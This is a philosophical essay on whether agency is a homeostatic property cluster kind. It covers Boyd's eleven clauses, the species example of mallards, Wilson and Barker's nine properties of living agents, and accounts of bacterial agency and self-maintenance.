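# Agency as a homeostatic property cluster kind with graded membership

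## What is a homeostatic property cluster kind?

A homeostatic property cluster kind, or cluster kind for short, is a category whose members tend to share a group of properties because causal processes keep those properties together. A member can lack any one of the properties and still belong. The philosopher Richard Boyd developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, and biological species became its standard example. Other philosophers have since applied it to genes and stem cells, and Robert A. Wilson argued in 2005 that it also fits what he called living agents, meaning living things in their role as bounded sources of action. Whether agency in general is a cluster kind, and whether an AI system could belong to it, depends on what counts as a cluster kind.

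### The trouble with species

On the older view of kinds, as Wilson (1996) describes it in *Promiscuous realism*, each natural kind has an essence, a set of intrinsic properties that are each necessary and together sufficient for belonging to the kind. This view works well for gold. Every gold atom has 79 protons, no other atom does, and the atomic structure explains gold's melting point.

Tigers have nothing that corresponds to gold's 79 protons. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. If a mutation spreads, later tigers may lack a feature that every earlier tiger had, and biologists will still count them as tigers. In *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007) review the usual objections to species essences (mutation, drift, change over time, vague boundaries) and conclude that none of them identifies the basic problem. They argue that the problem is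 that the members of a biological kind differ from one another by nature. Biologists cannot ignore the differences between tigers the way physicists can ignore any differences between two electrons, because natural selection works on the variation within a population and stops when that variation runs out.

One way to avoid the problem is to deny that species are kinds. Michael Ghiselin and David Hull argued in the 1970s that a species is a single individual, extended in space and time, with organisms as its parts. According to Brigandt's *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* (2009), most biologists and philosophers favour this view. Wilson and colleagues reply that the organisms of a species do not cohere as the parts of a body do and, more damagingly, that the proposal does not extend to the rest of biology. Ecologists generalise about predators, yet nobody thinks that spiders and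 sharks are parts of a single individual. This example also bears on agency, although Wilson and colleagues do not make the connection. If agents occur in many separate lineages, and perhaps outside biology, treating them all as one individual is no more promising than treating all predators as one.

### Natural kinds and the accommodation thesis

A natural kind is a category that supports induction and explanation because it matches causal structure in the world. *Natural Kinds* (Khalidi 2023) contrasts atoms of uranium-238 and flowering plants, which are natural kinds, with elements whose English names begin with "b" and plants with pink flowers, which are not. Khalidi points out that the word "natural" misleads people because it has so many opposites. The relevant opposite here is "arbitrary". The definition doesn't exclude social institutions or machines, and anyone who wants to exclude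 them needs an argument for doing so.

A property or category is projectible when its observed cases are a good guide to unobserved ones. Boyd's example is the yellow flame. A chemist who sees several sodium salts turn a flame yellow can reasonably conclude that other sodium salts will too, because the colour comes from the sodium they all contain. If the chemist had grouped the samples arbitrarily, such as by the shelf they came from, the same results would give no reason to expect a yellow flame from the next jar on that shelf.

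Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, traces the worry about induction to John Locke. Locke held that people draw the boundaries between kinds themselves, and he also supposed that the hidden structure of substances fixes their observable powers. Together these views make reliable generalization in chemistry look impossible. If every sample of a substance so far has had some power because of its microstructure, that is a reason to expect the same power in the next sample only if its microstructure is similar, and an arbitrary definition of the substance gives no reason to think it is.

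Boyd's remedy is to "accommodate our categories to the causal structure of the world". He called this view the accommodation thesis in his 1999 essay *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa*. It holds that a kind is natural because sorting things by it helps people make better inferences, and that it does so because the sorting matches causes. How closely a definition should follow causal structure therefore depends on its use. Boyd expects convention to play little part in defining "gene" but to determine the definition of "fish fork" almost entirely. The definition of being legally married in New York State falls somewhere between, because it relies both on consent, which has real psychological content, and on fairly arbitrary rules about who counts as properly ordained clergy.

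The thesis ties naturalness to what people are trying to infer, which some philosophers take as an admission that kinds are conventional. Khalidi thinks this moves too quickly, since an interest in finding real groupings may be exactly the interest that reveals them. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, objects instead that philosophers overrate induction and explanation. He took the mark of natural kinds to be what people do with them, such as melting, breeding, mining and cultivating. It is unclear how far these uses differ in practice from induction and explanation, though, since a smelter relies on the next batch of ore behaving like the last one.

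### Boyd's eleven clauses

Boyd's 1999 essay sets out the theory in eleven clauses, most of which repeat a list from his *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). Later discussions often concentrate on the first two; *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters*, for instance, mentions the other nine in a note. But the rest also matter, particularly for a disputed category such as agency.

Under clause i, a family of properties occurs together in an important number of cases. This co-occurrence is contingent, meaning that having one of the properties does not logically require having the others.

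Clause ii gives the theory its name. In physiology, homeostasis is the regulation that holds body temperature or blood sugar steady against disturbance. Boyd acknowledges that he uses the word as a metaphor and that it is only sometimes literally true. He requires that the properties typically occur together for a causal reason. He allows two sorts of reason, and a kind can have both. The presence of some of the properties may favour the presence of the others, or some underlying mechanism or process may maintain them.

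The difference shows when a cluster loses a property. If a cluster consists of three properties, A, B and C, and each helps to sustain the other two, then losing A should weaken B and C, and the cluster may break up. If a separate mechanism produces all three, losing A leaves B and C unchanged as long as the mechanism keeps running, and the mechanism may even restore A. Knowing only that A, B and C occur together is not enough to tell which arrangement is in place. That requires interfering with one of them or finding a case in which one is missing. Boyd does not state this test, but it follows from his wording of the clause.

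Summaries of the theory often mention the mutual support among properties but omit the separate mechanism. For example, Magnus, in *NK≠HPC*, quotes Hilary Kornblith, an early adopter, as saying that the properties of a natural kind "work to maintain and reinforce each other". Magnus argues that the theory as most philosophers have received it differs from Boyd's own. Clause ii has also drawn most of the later criticism, from philosophers who doubt that every good kind has a homeostatic mechanism behind it. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, grant that the theory is becoming the received view but fault it for neglecting many kinds.

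Clause iii also requires that many of the properties, acting together with the mechanisms, produce effects of theoretical or practical importance. A cluster without such effects would not qualify, however stable it was. Clause ix adds that this importance is what makes the kind natural in the sense of the accommodation thesis.

Clauses iv and v concern the term for the kind. People apply the term to things in which most of the properties cluster, but nobody can define it by reflecting on its meaning. Its definition comes from the properties and mechanisms, and investigators have to find out which ones belong in it. Boyd's allies Wilson and colleagues differ from him slightly on what belongs in the definition. They take the defining properties to be the "causally basic" ones, which give rise to many of an individual's other features. They usually leave the underlying mechanisms out, but would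 include some if the science supported doing so. This disagreement hardly matters for species, but it matters much more for something that has the properties without the mechanisms.

Four clauses deal with imperfect cases. A thing may have only some of the properties, or only some of the mechanisms may operate in it (clause vi). We then need theory, not just the concept, to decide how much each absence matters (clause vii). In some cases, membership is indeterminate even given all the facts and all the true theories (clause viii). Replacing the term with a much more precise one would not preserve the kind, because it would require either insisting on distinctions that make no causal difference or overlooking similarities that do (clause x).

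Wilson and colleagues illustrate the imperfect cases with a kind whose cluster has ten properties, a to j. One individual has a, c, e and g, and another has b, d, f and h. Both may belong to the kind although they share none of these properties, while a third individual with g, h, i and j may not belong, although it shares one property with each of them. Settling which individuals belong takes more than counting properties. It requires knowing which properties depend on which and how much of the causal organisation survives when some are missing, and even that may not be enough. The example is looser than Boyd's own wording. If members must have most of the ten properties, each has at least six, so any two members share at least two.

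Boyd defends clause x in *How to Be a Moral Realist* with an example about health. Suppose that researchers comparing medical treatments have to rank every pair of patients by health, including pairs that medicine gives no basis for ranking. They would rank the unclear pairs in a way that avoided favouring one treatment. A natural kind has the opposite function, because people use it to push their expectations in a particular direction. The researchers' neutral choice therefore suggests that the extra precision reflects nothing about health itself. For borderline cases, Boyd advises describing in detail how they resemble typical members and how they differ. The clauses leave open whether that amounts to membership by degrees.

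Clause xi, on historical identity, is missing from the 1988 list. It allows a kind to remain the same kind while its defining cluster changes over time. The properties that qualify something for membership may differ from one date to another, provided that the history connecting them matters for explanation and induction.

### A species worked through

Wilson and colleagues describe how species in general meet these conditions, and their account applies easily to the mallard, a common dabbling duck. Mallards tend to have a broad bill that strains food from the water, webbed feet, characteristic calls and courtship displays, and similar genotypes. Drakes in breeding plumage also have a glossy green head. An observer who sees the head can predict the bill and feet with some confidence.

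Several processes keep these properties together. Interbreeding spreads genes that are already common among mallards and carries useful new ones through the population, while foreign genes that work poorly with the common ones tend to disappear. Genotype influences courtship and helps determine whether a pairing produces viable and fertile young. The ability to interbreed and the shared genotype therefore support each other, which is the first arrangement that clause ii allows. Common descent and shared development act more broadly. Mallards descend from the same ancestral population, and the way a duck embryo develops limits the variants that can appear. Living in similar wetlands also exposes them to similar selection.

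Wilson and colleagues count descent and the ability to interbreed, which are relations between organisms, among the features that can define a species. Such a definition can therefore depend on an organism's history and surroundings as well as its internal makeup. They leave it to biologists to determine which process contributes most to keeping a species' features clustered together, and they expect the answer to vary. Interbreeding, for example, contributes nothing in asexual species.

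Female mallards never have a green head, drakes lose theirs for part of the summer, and ducklings look like neither parent. Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen objected in 2005 that a theory of shared properties cannot accommodate such regular differences within a species. Wilson and colleagues call the objection bizarre. They reply that the members share conditional properties, such as having a green head if they are adult males in breeding plumage. This reply works only on a fairly strong reading of "if". Read as a bare logical conditional, the statement is true of anything that is not an adult male in breeding plumage, including hens of other species and stones. The conditional has to describe how mallards develop, so that a hen has the property because an embryo of her stock would have grown a green head had it been male. On that reading the reply succeeds by appealing to a mechanism.

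An albino drake has no green head and a sterile hen cannot breed, but biologists would still classify both as mallards because each has mallard parents and developed as mallards do. Hybrids are harder to classify. Mallards breed with American black ducks, and the offspring are often fertile and may breed with either parent species. After a few generations, some birds have a mix of ancestry, plumage and genes that favours neither species. A wildlife agency could count any bird with more than half mallard ancestry as a mallard, which might be useful to hunters, but no biological process changes at one half.

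Boyd, crediting Darwin, argues that new species can form only if there are populations intermediate between the parent species and the emerging one. A classification that sorted every population into one or the other would hide the variation on which evolution depends.

Mallards will also change over time. Arnold Kluge argued in 2003 that anything homeostatic is by definition unable to evolve, which, if true, would rule out species as cluster kinds. His objection takes homeostasis to mean that the traits themselves stay fixed. Wilson and colleagues answer that interbreeding spreads a change from one place to the rest of the population rather than keeping traits fixed, which is why a species tends to change as a unit. If mallard bills grew narrower over the next hundred thousand years, the later birds could still count as mallards under clause xi.

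### Family resemblance and overall similarity

Cluster kinds are similar to what Ludwig Wittgenstein called family resemblance. His best-known example is the word "game". Board games, ball games and card games resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do, but no feature is common to all of them. A cluster kind has the same loose pattern of shared features, but a process holds the pattern together. Family resemblance doesn't require a process that makes competition, skill and amusement occur together, or that restores one of them when it goes missing.

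Boyd drew a similar contrast with certain "ordinary language" philosophers, who also thought that some words are defined by clusters of properties. In their view, as he reports it in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, the concept itself fixes which properties belong in the cluster and how much weight each one has, so a thoughtful speaker could work out the definition by reflection alone. For Boyd, the unity of the cluster is causal, and only investigation can reveal it. Hacking welcomed the theory of clusters but objected to Boyd's grouping Wittgenstein with these philosophers. He pointed out that Wittgenstein never held that the unity of such groups was conceptual, and had deliberately distinguished family-resemblance words from the names of biological species. If Hacking is right, the two ideas were never rivals, since they concern different sorts of word. "Agent" might then name a homeostatic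 property cluster, or it might be a word like "game", whose uses overlap without a common cause. A list of typical features can't settle which, because it would look the same in either case.

Classification by overall similarity also makes no reference to mechanisms. Pheneticists, the biologists who defend it, measure many traits, weighted or unweighted, and group organisms by their total resemblance. On plumage alone, this method would group a mallard hen with a female gadwall, another mottled brown duck, sooner than with a mallard drake. Adding more traits, especially genetic ones, would correct the mistake. But pheneticists can't use similarity to decide which traits to add, because, as Khalidi remarks, everything is similar to everything else in some respect. A cluster theorist can choose the traits that the mechanisms hold together.

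Resemblance also raises what Nelson Goodman called the problem of imperfect community. Any two of a red glass ball, a red wooden cube and a blue wooden ball share a colour, shape or material, but nothing unites all three, and hardly anyone would call them a kind. Hacking credits Boyd's theory with overcoming the problem but does not explain how. The mechanism is the obvious candidate, since no process tends to produce red things, round things and wooden things together.

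### Beyond species

Boyd introduced the theory in a defence of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and proposed moral goodness, knowledge and rationality as candidates alongside species. His sketch of goodness uses both halves of clause ii. Human goods such as friendship, autonomy and shared effort support one another when people have them in balance, and social arrangements such as mutual respect and access to education help to sustain them. Many philosophers reject this account of morality, but it shows that Boyd did not think a cluster kind had to consist of organisms or be held together by genes.

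Stem cells are a less contentious example than species, and they are closer to agency because biologists mainly want to explain what they can do. A stem cell can renew itself by division and can give rise to other types of cell. Wilson and colleagues list eight typical features of stem cells, each with exceptions. Biologists have looked for a hidden feature that all stem cells share. Three studies each found a large set of genes that are more active in stem cells than in some other cells, but only one gene appeared in all three sets. Even the defining capacities depend heavily on chemical signals and contact with neighbouring cells, so moving a cell can change what it can become.

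The extension has met most resistance over kinds of people. Hacking argued that a classification such as "multiple personality" changes the people it describes. They learn that it applies to them and behave differently, and the classification then shifts to fit them, which does not happen with sodium. Boyd did not deny such effects, but held that they work through ordinary causes, like any other influence on behaviour, and that a kind people have partly made can still support good inferences. Hacking was unpersuaded, and questioned what it added to say that a classification's influence works through causes, when the same is true of fish forks.

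## Who has argued that agents form such a kind?

The claim that agents form a cluster kind comes from the philosophy of biology and covers only living agents. Wilson (2005) proposed it in *Genes and the Agents of Life* while working out what an organism is. He and Matthew Barker later defended it in an encyclopedia entry, which they have since rewritten. Wilson uses "agent" far more broadly than most philosophers do, so the claim is easy to misread.

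### Agents as bounded causes

Wilson defines an agent as "an individual entity that is a locus of causation or action". Causes operate from it and through it, and it has a boundary between what is inside it and what is outside. He lists rocks, tables, tectonic plates and stars as physical agents. His biological agents range from proteins and genes to species, and his social agents include both people and institutions. He prefers to exclude processes, events, properties and fields, but he doesn't insist on it. He notes that people treat some winds as individuals, for instance when they name a hurricane.

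The definition doesn't require a goal, a mind or any control over what happens. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Biological Notion of Individual*, as it stood in 2016, Wilson and Barker call this notion of agency "deflationary". It allows a species to be an agent even if the species is a product of evolutionary processes rather than a cause of them. They add that the vast majority of biological agents are not psychological agents.

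The philosopher Marcel Weber, in his review of *Genes and the Agents of Life*, found Wilson's use of "agent" strange. He objects that people ordinarily attribute agency to things that can act, which might include a few animals but certainly not mitochondria. He argues that Wilson has to count even a raindrop as an agent, because it has a boundary and can act as a prism. Weber thinks Wilson could just as well say "thing" or "body" in many of his examples, or "mechanism" for something like the digestive system.

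Wilson can accept the raindrop as an agent, since he already accepts rocks. But a category that broad is a poor candidate for a natural kind. A rock and a trade union both have boundaries and effects, but nobody could predict what a union will do by studying rocks. Weber suggests that the word might still be useful if some narrower group of agents formed a natural kind, and Wilson argues that living agents do.

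### Living agents as a cluster kind

A living agent is a biological agent that is alive. According to Wilson and Barker, living agents

- have specialized parts of different sorts
- have internal mechanisms of several kinds
- are built from many organic molecules, among them proteins and nucleic acids
- grow and develop
- reproduce
- repair themselves
- have a metabolism
- bear adaptations to their environments
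- construct the niches they occupy, as beavers do when they build dams.

The same nine appear in the 2005 book. A member needs only some sufficient combination of them. Wilson and Barker give three reasons for defining living agents this way.

One reason Wilson and Barker give for treating living agents as a cluster kind is that living things have too complex a structure for a single property to define them. Even if every living thing turned out to have a metabolism, they would resist calling metabolism the essence of life, because they doubt that this would be a useful way to think of it. That is more a statement of preference than an argument, and a critic could draw on Weber's reply to Wilson's view that genes are also a cluster kind. Weber argues that one property is enough to define a gene. Something is a gene if it is part of a nucleic acid molecule and determines the linear sequence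 of an RNA or a protein, so the rest of the cluster is unnecessary. Someone who thinks that metabolism defines life could say the same about living agents. The best answer would be a case of life without metabolism, or of metabolism without life. A dormant bacterial spore, which has almost no detectable metabolism, might be an example of the first, although Wilson and Barker do not use it.

Wilson and Barker also want a definition that tolerates exceptions. A sterile animal cannot reproduce, many adults have stopped growing, and a badly damaged organism may no longer be able to repair itself, yet all of them are alive. But Weber asks how many exceptions the gene cluster can have before they refute it, and the same question applies here. Wilson and Barker think that some self-catalysing chemical reactions share some of the nine properties without being living agents, so there must be a threshold,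 but they do not say which combinations of properties reach it.

Their remaining reason is that causal mechanisms and constraints make the properties occur together, so whether something is alive depends largely on how the world is, not on how people choose to classify it. Their argument depends mostly on this reason, because a family-resemblance concept handles complexity and exceptions just as well.

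It is also the least developed of the three. For species, Wilson and his co-authors could point to interbreeding, common descent and shared development. For living agents, the 2016 entry asserts that there are specific mechanisms but doesn't name them. Some are easy to suggest. Metabolism provides the energy and materials for growth and repair, and reproduction with inherited variation allows natural selection to produce adaptations. The properties in the cluster would then support each other, which Boyd's definition allows. But this is a reconstruction, and a further difficulty is that having internal mechanisms is already one of the properties the mechanisms are supposed to hold together.

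Other writers respond to the same variety by splitting the category. Wilson's earlier, single-author version of the entry discusses the philosopher Jack Wilson, who holds that the label "living" lumps together at least three kinds of thing, which he calls genetic, functional and developmental. The botanist John Harper similarly distinguished two senses of "individual" for plants. Each trunk in a clonal aspen grove is one individual in the first sense (a ramet), and the whole grove is one individual in the second (a genet).

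Wilson and Barker reply that splitting a varied category will probably reveal more variation within each part. They add that a general category can survive being split, just as hammers and saws are both tools despite their differences. This comparison is too weak to support the cluster view, which requires living agents to be more unified than tools are. "Tool" is a good category, but hardly anyone would call it a natural kind, and few generalizations apply to tools in general.

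### Organisms and the borderline cases

Not all living agents are organisms. A living heart, for example, has many of the nine properties but is only part of an organism. Wilson therefore adds two conditions, which gives his account three parts. An organism is a living agent for at least some of its existence. It belongs to a reproductive lineage in which at least some members can have a life cycle that repeats from one generation to the next. It also has a minimal degree of autonomy, meaning some control over itself and relative freedom from control by its surroundings and other agents. Wilson and Barker also require an organism to be physically continuous and bounded.

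The lineage condition is worded to include sterile worker termites, since other members of their lineage reproduce. In their 2016 entry, Wilson and Barker apply the account to twenty cases, including these five.

| Case | Living agent? | Reproductive lineage? | Minimal autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses | Borderline | Yes | Often questionable |
| Bodily organs | Yes | No | Very limited, if any |
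| Colonies of social insects | Left open | Yes | Yes |
| Gaia, the Earth regarded as one living system | Its defenders suggest so, less obviously | No | Its defenders suggest so |
| Artificial life | No | Perhaps, in a modified sense | Perhaps |

Viruses are doubtful cases of organisms because they depend so heavily on the cells they infect. An insect colony would be an organism, a "superorganism", if and only if the colony as a whole were a living agent. The Earth has no parents or offspring, so it would not be an organism even if defenders of the Gaia hypothesis were right about everything else.

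Only the first column involves the cluster. Belonging to a lineage is a separate condition, not one of the nine properties, and Wilson and Barker say that a first or last living thing fails it if it is not in a lineage. Weber praises the account because it could accommodate an organism that scientists created from scratch in a laboratory. He reasons that such an organism would lack a lineage but could still belong, because a member of a cluster kind can lack a property. On Wilson and Barker's account, however, a laboratory-made cell that left no descendants would presumably be a living agent but not an organism.

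Wilson and Barker also need more than the cluster to exclude artificial life, such as simulated creatures that can reproduce and evolve inside a computer. A living agent may lack any one of the nine properties, so the creatures' lack of proteins and nucleic acids can't be the reason. Wilson and Barker exclude them because both the creatures and their environments are simulations. Presumably they think a simulated metabolism is not a metabolism, just as simulated digestion doesn't break down food.

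This view is reasonable but limited, because it would not exclude a robot that really repaired its own parts or a cell built from unfamiliar chemicals. Those cases would still have to be checked against the list. The verdict also concerns life, not agency. In Wilson's broad sense, both the computer that runs the simulation and the desk it stands on are agents.

### Life and action

The nine properties describe being alive much better than they describe acting. An oak tree has all of them. The list doesn't include perceiving, pursuing a goal or choosing between options, and only niche construction comes close to being something a creature does to its surroundings.

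Autonomy is the feature in Wilson's account that most resembles agency in the ordinary sense. In the earlier version of the entry, he explains it as organisms' ability to "act for themselves" and to structure their own lives. But he uses autonomy to distinguish organisms from other living agents, and does not include it in the cluster.

Wilson and Barker's own verdicts suggest that autonomy does not always accompany the other properties in the cluster. They count a kidney as a living agent with little or no autonomy, and they think some genes have autonomy but are not living agents. If life and autonomy can each occur without the other, a good argument that the properties of life form a cluster kind does not establish that the properties of action do. They also accept that norms probably play some part in judging how much freedom is enough for autonomy. That would make autonomy an awkward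 member of the cluster, because their third reason appeals to how the world is apart from human conventions.

Mann (2024), in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart*, similarly argues that the concept of an individual agent is distinct from concepts of the organism. She complains that talk of biological agency is usually just another way to describe organisms, and she wants an account of what makes something an individual agent that stands alongside the accounts of organisms and of units of evolution.

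Wilson himself draws a related contrast between life and mind. Human beings are the standard example of things with minds, whereas all organisms are standard examples of living things. Living agents also depend on their bodies in a way that thinkers, as people usually imagine them, do not. A living thing has to be physically continuous to remain the same living thing, but science fiction readers easily follow a mind from one body to another. Wilson mentions that traditional research in artificial intelligence likewise treated a body as an add-on. His cluster is designed for living agents. Extending the claim to agents in general would require choosing a category narrower than bounded causes but not restricted to living things, and then finding its properties and mechanisms afresh.

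### How the encyclopedia entry changed

In the 2016 version of what is now the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals*, Wilson and Barker stated outright that living agents form a cluster kind, and they defended the definition through much of a long section. They cut most of this when they rewrote the entry in 2019 and did not restore it in their January 2024 revision, so the current entry contains almost none of it.

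Wilson and Barker now give the cluster view one sentence, in a discussion of why biologists so often describe cells and genes in psychological terms. They list four answers. Wilson's own is that these metaphors draw attention to the causal role of a biological individual by likening it to a human agent, and they mention that this idea belongs to his three-part view, which draws on the theory of cluster kinds. Samir Okasha thinks the metaphor fits where behaviour is flexible and goal-directed and the organism shows adaptation. Carrie Figdor thinks the psychological terms are literally true, and Peter Godfrey-Smith looks to the evolution of subjectivity. The entry therefore presents the cluster view as background to one of these four answers, not as a contender in a debate about what living agents are.

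Wilson and Barker still list properties of living agents, but they no longer give the cluster definition. They keep seven of the original nine properties and drop adaptation to the environment and niche construction, the two that most directly connected a living thing with its surroundings. They may not have meant much by the omissions, since they do not present the new list as complete.

Some of the classifications have changed too. The 2016 entry listed ribosomes, the structures in cells that assemble proteins, among living things that are not organisms. The newer entry does not count them as living agents. Some viruses have moved from borderline cases to plausible candidates. Honey bee colonies, whose status the 2016 entry left open, now count as living agents only in a metaphorical sense.

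Wilson and Barker may have cut the defence without abandoning the view, since an encyclopedia entry has to survey a field and they still cite the 2005 book with approval. Their changed verdicts on ribosomes and viruses are a bigger problem for the definition, because they worked from nearly the same properties as before. A ribosome contains both nucleic acid and protein and has specialized parts, but it doesn't reproduce or have its own metabolism. The cluster definition doesn't specify which combinations of properties are sufficient, so it can't settle on its own whether that is enough.

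The newer entry also reports a more radical view, from Carlos Mariscal and W. Ford Doolittle, that life is a single individual made up of the last common ancestor of all living things and everything descended from it. They deny that living things form a natural kind at all. If they are right, there is no kind for Wilson's nine properties to define.

The 2024 revision gives more space to agency in a stronger sense. It adds a passage on Denis Walsh, who bases a general view of evolution on the goal-directed agency of organisms, and Fermín Fulda, who proposes autonomous agency as a criterion for being a biological individual. Fulda holds that clear cases of biological individuals, such as multicellular organisms, have strong autonomous agency, while the problematic cases show only a weak form of dependence between agents.

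## Which properties make up agency, and what keeps them together?

Philosophers and biologists have proposed several lists of properties for agents in general, as opposed to Wilson's living agents. None of the authors discussed here calls agency a cluster kind, and two of the lists give conditions that every agent must meet, which is closer to an essence. So a cluster theorist has to use these properties for a purpose their authors did not have.

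The list of properties will depend on which agents it starts from. Philosophers have mostly started from human intentional action, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, thinks this makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler agents. The theoretical biologist James DiFrisco prefers to keep the human model. He told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it throughout biology risks crediting all life with a hidden self-awareness. His point isn't decisive, because on Boyd's theory the history of a word doesn't settle what belongs in a kind. But it is a fair warning that findings about people may not apply to bacteria, even if we call both agents.

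### Three lists and one bacterium

Most of these authors use the same example, the bacterium *E. coli* swimming towards food. It moves in straight runs, each ending in a tumble that turns it in a random direction. As it swims, it senses whether the concentration of a nutrient is rising or falling. When the concentration rises, it runs for longer before the next tumble, so its path drifts towards the food.

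Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, treat this bacterium as a clear case of an agent because it meets three conditions. One of them, individuality, requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. The bacterium does this by building its own membrane, whereas a desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.

Their second condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be the active source of what passes between it and its surroundings. Barandiaran and his co-authors found this hard to define and settled on modulation, in which the system temporarily changes some of the conditions under which it interacts with its environment. If S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment and Q those conditions, then, in slightly simplified notation, dS/dt = F(S, E; Q) and dE/dt = G(S, E; Q).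 These two equations treat both sides alike. The asymmetry comes from a third, Δp = H(S), in which the system's own state changes p, some of the conditions in Q. For example, a diver's push changes standing on rock into free fall, and a bacterium that delays its tumble changes which concentrations it will meet next. Energy use is not the test, because a gliding bird acts while the wind supplies most of the energy. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way after the first moment.

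The remaining condition, normativity, requires that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A bacterium that swims away from food fails by such a standard because it needs the food to stay alive, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

Barandiaran and colleagues also describe interactions that meet only some of the conditions. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease comes from the person but follows no norm. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother does the warming. These cases give the cluster view some support, because Boyd requires that having one property should not logically guarantee the others. The support is limited because Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent relative to a particular interaction, and the same kitten is an agent when it crawls towards milk. The cases therefore show that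 an interaction can have some of the properties without the others, but not that any animal lacks them. Barandiaran and colleagues also treat individuality as a precondition for the other two conditions, so the properties occur together partly for conceptual reasons.

Potter and Mitchell (2022) give a longer list of eight criteria in *Naturalising Agent Causation*. They want to show that a whole organism can cause things, not only its molecules and the events around it. The table applies their criteria to the bacterium.

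| Criterion | What it requires | In the bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A physical boundary, and work that keeps the inside different from the outside | The membrane shelters the cell's chemistry, and receptors pass signals across it |
| Persistence | Lasting through constant self-renewal | The cell replaces its molecules while its organization continues |
| Endogenous activity | Activity that starts inside, which outside events only adjust | The cell runs and tumbles even where there is no gradient |
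| Holistic integration | Parts that constrain one another, so that no single part determines behaviour | The cell's metabolic state changes its response to the same nutrient |
| Low-level indeterminacy | Physics at the smallest scale does not fix what happens next | True of its molecules, as of all matter |
| Multiple realisability | Effects that depend on a pattern, whatever its exact physical make-up | Different sets of occupied receptors can lead to the same run |
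| Historicity | A past that explains why the system responds as it does | Ancestors that approached this nutrient survived |
| Agent-level normativity | Things that are good or bad for the whole system | Food matters to the cell, not to its flagellum |

Potter and Mitchell illustrate the criterion of multiple realisability with neurons, so the bacterial example is an extrapolation. They hold that each of the eight criteria is necessary and comes in degrees, and that the criteria "overlap and co-depend".

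In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026), Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms for coherence, which stop them from undermining with one action what they are trying to achieve with another. He is writing about AI systems, but the property he adds is just as relevant to animals. He gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep his friends' good opinion. If the guest trades one goal against the other differently from minute to minute, he may achieve neither. A bacterium has less scope for such inconsistency because the signals it responds to, including food, acidity and temperature, all affect when it next tumbles.

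Not everything on these lists belongs in a cluster. Low-level indeterminacy is true of rocks, so it predicts nothing about agents. Multiple realisability is nearly as common, since countless arrangements of molecules give a gas the same pressure. Persistence and historicity describe processes that might produce the other properties, and they fit better among the mechanisms. Other candidates are missing because the lists start from simple organisms. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, includes long-term planning and acting for reasons, which a cluster theorist could add as properties that only some members have. Merging what overlaps leaves seven properties that a typical agent might be expected to have:

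- a boundary that it maintains for itself
- activity that starts inside it
- regulation of its dealings with its surroundings
- standards of success and failure that apply to it as a whole
- integration of its parts
- flexible pursuit of goals, which means getting back on course after a disturbance and reaching the same end from different starting points
- coherence among its goals.

### Self-maintenance

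The best-developed candidate for a homeostatic mechanism is self-maintenance. In Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, an agent's processes form a network in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down outside the network. For example, a bacterium's metabolism supplies the material for its enzymes and membrane, the membrane keeps the enzymes together, and the enzymes run the metabolism.

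Barandiaran and colleagues derive their three conditions from this arrangement. The network determines its own boundary, because a process belongs to it only if it both supports the network and depends on it. Sunlight supports a plant but does not depend on it, so it is not part of the plant. Because the network can break down, some circumstances are good or bad for it, and this gives rise to norms. To last, the network must also regulate its exchanges with its surroundings, since supplies run out and surroundings change.

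This last step is weaker than the others. A self-producing network in a steady bath of nutrients could last a long time without regulating anything, which may be why the definition lists regulation separately. The link between self-production and regulation is causal and has exceptions, which fits a cluster theory. The link between self-maintenance and norms is too tight to fit. If being good for a system just means helping to maintain it, then self-maintaining systems have norms by definition, and there is no co-occurrence to explain.

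The bacterium's properties depend on one another to different degrees. If its membrane bursts, its contents leak out and metabolism stops, so it can no longer swim. But a strain that has lost its flagella can still grow well in a rich broth, because self-maintenance depends on swimming only where food is hard to find.

The mechanism operates within one system and is almost literally homeostatic, because a cell repairs its own damage. It does not explain coherence among goals, and does not easily explain goals other than survival. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, points out that an animal can aim to eat a particular insect, or to cool itself slightly, and survive if it fails. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that norms may be stronger or weaker, and may come from habits and social life as well as metabolism. Pacific salmon are a harder case because they swim upriver to spawn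 and then die, so their most striking pursuit of a goal ends their self-maintenance.

### The same organization as definition and as cause

Fulda mainly compares two accounts of agency. On the constitutive account, associated with Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio and with Barandiaran and colleagues, a system is an agent because it has a self-maintaining organization and interacts with its environment in ways that help maintain it. Denis Walsh's dynamical account defines agency by a pattern of behaviour. An agent has goals, a repertoire of possible responses, and surroundings that help or hinder it, and tends to produce whichever response its goals require.

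When a bacterium swims in a glucose gradient, a defender of the constitutive account looks at how swimming contributes to the metabolism that powers it. A defender of the dynamical account looks at what the same bacterium would have done in other circumstances. If the glucose had been elsewhere, or one internal pathway had failed, it would have used another response from its repertoire that still led to the glucose. On this account, that flexibility makes the bacterium an agent, and its internal organization produces the flexibility. Self-maintenance is therefore part of what agency is on the constitutive account, but a cause of agency on the dynamical account.

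Fulda proposes identifying agency by its pattern of behaviour and then using self-maintenance to explain how organisms produce that pattern. He compares agency to viscosity. Honey, water and milk are made of different molecules, but they all resist flowing. Physicists can study this resistance without first describing the molecules.

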